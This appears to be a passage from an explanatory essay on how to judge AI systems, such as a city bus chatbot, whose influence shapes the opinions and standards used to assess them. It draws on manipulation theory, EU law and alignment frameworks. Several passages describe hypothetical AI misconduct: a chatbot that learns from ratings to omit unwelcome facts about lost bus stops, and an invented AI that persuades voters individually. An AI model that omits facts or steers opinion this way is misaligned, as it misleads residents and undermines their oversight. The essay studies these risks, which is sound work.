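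Suppose a man who loves martinis knows he shouldn't drink. If his friends openly tempt him by displaying martinis in front of him, the decision to drink is still his. Now suppose other friends, who know he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues say these friends manipulated him, even though the articles were accurate and he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

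This account suits the council because applying it doesn't require a poll. Proving that somebody was manipulated requires evidence about effects, which may be impossible to get, so Susser and colleagues focus on *manipulative practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Such practices are hidden, exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and target individuals, though only being hidden is strictly necessary. The council can look for them in the chatbot's instructions, training and logs.

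Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation also requires that somebody intended to hide the influence. By that definition, a chatbot that learned from thumbs-up ratings to leave out the lost stops, without anyone planning it, has not manipulated anyone. The omission biases the council's poll as much as a planned one would, so the council needs a broader test.

They also think that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. The experiments on slanted models and autocomplete give some reason to doubt this, because people who knew about the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. The council should therefore check separately whether residents can see the chatbot's influence and whether they can resist it.

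This standard depends on people's expectations, though not directly on their preferences. Nobody is aware of everything that affects their decisions, so Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture, but if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put it there, they could not guess that. If residents came to assume that every assistant favours its supplier, a slant that counts as hidden today would no longer count, even if the assistant had not changed. The standard can therefore weaken as people get used to a practice, much as complaints about a lost bus stop fade.

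### What European law requires

Two EU laws turn parts of this standard into rules. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

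The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition. The word "purposefully" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers techniques that nobody designed. The ban is also narrow in some ways, because it requires significant harm. A slightly slanted answer about buses might shift the views of thousands of residents by a few points each without significantly harming any of them. A regulator would also have to show what people would otherwise have decided, which again requires an unexposed baseline.

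This ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act left it in place. The amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These cover sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, rather than public opinion, and took effect on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

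Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a user's personal data. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled that Facebook and Instagram had made this option too hard to find and keep. Both apps returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the court's reasoning that users choose a feed deliberately, that they don't undo that choice by opening another page, and that having to choose repeatedly wears them out. The court ordered Meta to save users' choice.

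The court counted one user's ability to refuse profiling as important, regardless of how many people wanted a feed without it. But Article 38 only bars the alternative feed from using profiling. A list of the most popular posts in the country needs no profiling, and it could promote activists over news much as X's algorithm did. The effects of a profiled feed may also last after it is switched off, because people keep following the accounts it showed them.

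Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the control they have won. If only 2% do, the rest may be satisfied, resigned or unaware of the option, so a platform that cited this figure in its defence would again be relying on a preference-based benchmark.

Regulators have begun to question the default feed as well. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that in July the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach over "addictive design" and wanted its recommender to focus less on engagement. The Commission has also preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its feed's "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Changing the default would affect people who never open the settings. But neither finding is final, and fair influence would not improve the buses, since a chatbot can describe a bad network honestly.

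### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment sets limits on the whole course of a person's preferences instead of on single conversations. Besides the cap on influence, it has four constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants and their goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person should not wish that things had gone differently.
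- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement has the circle built into it. Kanwal and Tran write it as

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied those preferences make the person with what happened, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed. But $\theta_T$ is partly a result of $\tau$. Once the conspiracy videos have converted Bob, he is glad to have watched them and has nothing to regret.

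Inner coherence has a similar weakness. A half-converted Bob might enjoy videos that still conflict with his values, but once fully converted he would feel no conflict. Taken alone, these two constraints would favour full conversion over partial.

Epistemic integrity is more independent, because passenger counts are the same whatever anybody wants. If $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ is the error in a belief at step $t$, the constraint requires

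$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

for every belief that affects the person's preferences. This would stop a system from converting Bob with false claims. However, if Maria already assumes that her stop will stay, a chatbot that never mentions the stops leaves her error exactly as it was and passes. Kanwal and Tran say that systems may also correct errors where good evidence exists, but the constraint only tells them not to make errors worse. The council could ask for more and require that residents know more about the lost stops after a conversation than they did before.

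Empowerment would favour the three-month trial of a reopened stop over a plan that sells the spare buses. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment, and they leave every tolerance, distance measure and baseline open. They say that these choices are partly moral and that their five constraints are only one possible set. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The framework still requires value judgements, but it splits one large judgement into parts that people can examine separately.

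### What people can do, and what an assistant owes them

Nussbaum proposes judging societies by what people are able to do and be. Her list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and she wants every citizen to reach a minimum level of each. For the bus network, the council might ask whether every resident without a car can reach a doctor within 45 minutes. It can answer this with a map and a timetable, and the answer stays the same even if Maria stops wanting the bus back or the chatbot praises the new routes.

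The council could test how the chatbot affects practical reason, roughly the ability to think critically about how to live, by asking regular users to explain the best case against the new network without help. If they do worse than other residents of similar age and education, the chatbot may be weakening their judgement, however much they like it. The comparison would need care, because people who rely on a chatbot may have known less to begin with.

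The council still has to consider preferences when it interprets the results. If few people from an estate visit the clinic, they may be unable to get there or may not want to go, and only the first is a missing capability. Somebody also has to choose 45 minutes instead of 30. Nussbaum gives people's informed desires a supporting role in justifying her list, partly because a list that nobody came to want would not last.

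Rights can protect such a minimum even when a majority is content without it. In the Meta case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) treated users' freedom to gather information as a fundamental right. A user who wants an unprofiled feed keeps that right even if most people are happy with the profiled one.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each AI system should be judged by the norms of its role. They point out that people who rate chatbot answers for developers are often judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, and the system should meet that standard rather than the raters' wishes.

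On this account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, and does not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of others. A city chatbot that met this standard would tell Maria about her stop even if she liked the answer less.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these norms, but they do not think every view must carry equal weight. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Similarly, the council might let residents of the estates decide whether the chatbot describes the lost stops fairly, since they know the most about those stops.

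If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people *would* agree on. But this is another idealised preference that somebody has to predict. The meaning of a role can also change. People who have only ever used assistants that agree with them may come to think that a helpful assistant is an agreeable one, and rate answers accordingly.

### The power to refuse and replace

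Schumpeter's redefinition of democracy as a competition for votes offers a less demanding standard. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defended it in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), arguing that the main value of elections is that they let a society change its government without bloodshed. He did not claim that elections express a popular will or select wise leaders.

To show how little this requires, he imagined a coin toss that decides whether a government stays in office. The losing side may accept the result because waiting for the next toss, which it could win, is better than fighting. Real votes add some information about how many people would resist. But even coin tosses would sometimes remove governments, and propaganda could not influence them.

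Under this standard, an auditor would estimate how quickly the city council could switch off or replace the chatbot and the planning software, and at what cost. The auditor can check what this depends on, such as when the contract ends, whether another supplier could use the data, and whether the city still employs people who can plan a route. Suppose replacing the software would take three months today, but two years once the last planners have retired. Residents' approval could stay at seventy percent while the council lost most of its power to respond if approval later fell.

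The standard works only if somebody wants to use the power to replace a system. A chatbot that keeps residents satisfied by keeping them uninformed may never be replaced. Przeworski's coin suggests a partial remedy. When a contract ended, the council could draw lots to decide whether the supplier had to sit out the next one. The council would then sometimes remove a system that nobody was dissatisfied with, and residents would find out what life was like without it. The city would lose some good suppliers, and their replacements might have the same slant.

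People can also vote to give up elections. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a referendum held in Qatar in November 2024, only weeks after the emir announced it. In that referendum, 90.6% of voters chose to end elections for the country's legislative council. A minimalist would object to this result even if people had voted for it sincerely, because it removed their means of acting on a change of mind.

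Altman's main example is an invented scenario set in a European country in 2029. An AI system drafts a citizens' initiative, collects the signatures and persuades voters individually. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and the voting itself follows every rule. The scenario illustrates how a public could keep its formal power to refuse while one well-funded group supplied most of the reasons for using that power, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

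### Opinions with separate sources

Altman argues that citizens' initiatives stabilize a democracy only if independent organizations can debate and oppose them. Such organizations resemble what the American philosopher John Dewey called a *public*, people who share a problem, recognize that they share it and act together to solve it. Unlike the participants in a weekend poll, the members of a union, party or tenants' association meet repeatedly. They learn to bargain and have reason to accept losing today because they may win later. If Disch is right that no popular will exists before somebody speaks for it, the council should protect the variety of people who can speak for it.

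David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a public that formed to debate an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but patients and donors' families won a place in the debate. Agreement took a decade and did not fully satisfy everyone. The patients could contribute because they had learned about kidney disease by living with it, not from the algorithm or its designers.

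The council could measure how varied residents' sources are by borrowing a formula that economists use for competition between firms. If $p_i$ is the share of residents' information about the buses that comes from source $i$, the effective number of sources is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Suppose 60% comes from the chatbot, 20% from the local paper and 20% from a tenants' association. Then $N$ is about 2.3. If the paper's only reporter starts to rely on the chatbot, the shares become 80% for the chatbot and 20% for the association, and $N$ falls to about 1.5, although residents still read the same paper and the number of newspapers and associations has not changed.

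The formula does not measure the quality of the sources. Clubs and associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis win support, so an active public is not necessarily democratic. Preferences also still matter, because associations survive only if people want to join them. People may have less reason to join if a chatbot answers every question immediately.

### The objection that someone must choose

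All these standards face the objection that somebody has to choose them, and AI systems can influence whoever does. Suppose residents can vote on the rule that everyone can reach a doctor within 45 minutes. After years of using a chatbot that talks only about average journey times, they replace the rule with a target for the average journey, which the new network already meets. The network then passes because the standard has changed, just as a change in opinion let it pass the council's poll.

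Experts and judges use the same AI assistants and read the same feeds as the public, so letting them choose the standards does not solve the problem. Asking the public to approve the experts brings the problem back, because AI systems also shape the preferences behind that approval. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty when they write that a society that wants AI to follow collective standards must make sure that "a 'we' exists to endorse them".

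The objection shows that no standard is free of influence, but the system being judged can have influenced some standards far more than others. A chatbot that the city bought in 2025 cannot have influenced a 45-minute rule from 2015. Car advertising may have affected the rule, but car makers had no reason to make that chatbot look good. This protection will weaken over time, because each new standard will come from people who grew up with earlier AI systems.

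### Whether slowing the circle is enough

A common reply is that a society can set a standard in advance, let people contest it, and revise it by known rules. AI systems would still influence the standard they are judged by, but more slowly and in public view. How much this helps depends on what happens during the delay.

Altman proposes a mandatory waiting period between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, with time for moderated debate. If a single round of persuasion moved residents by nine points and the effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did, a month's wait would reduce the shift to about 3.6 points. The wait alone would achieve very little if the chatbot kept repeating its case throughout that month.

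The council could guard against steady influence by limiting how far each revision moves the standard. In the version of the invented city where nothing pulls opinion back, residents move from 40 to 67 on the bus scale in four years. A standard that followed opinion every month would also move to 67. If the council instead reviewed the standard every four years and could change it by at most five points each time, the standard would be at 45 after the first review and would take 24 years to reach 67. Sweden slows changes to its constitution in a related way, by requiring parliament to approve an amendment twice, with an election in between.

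Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence requires an estimate of what people would have wanted without that influence. A cap on revisions applies to a written rule, so anyone can check whether the council has kept to it. It also makes the change in preferences visible, because at the first review residents want 67 while the standard is still 40, and opponents can ask what caused the gap. But if residents changed their minds because they had tried the faster buses and found them better, the cap forces the council to use a worse standard for decades.

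The Meta case tested a standard that lawmakers set early and others later contested. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, could enforce the Act in court without showing that most users agreed. It sued ahead of the Dutch election of 29 October 2025 and won a court order on 2 October. The appeal court then suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta changed its apps on 6 January, more than two months after the vote.

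In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in fifty days. Meta still denies that it broke the law and, Fabbri reports, has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. According to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), Meta has changed the feeds only for users in the Netherlands, although the same law applies throughout the EU.

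The standard therefore survived a challenge from a very large company, but it did not protect the election that had made the case urgent. Delay can protect a standard from a sudden swing in opinion, but it can also leave a feed in place during a legal dispute.

Making a change visible also helps only if someone has reason to question it. If everyone at the council's review had learned about the buses from the same chatbot, they might see the move from 40 to 67 as progress and approve the new standard without dispute. A tenants' association with its own records of who lost a stop could at least give them a reason to question it.
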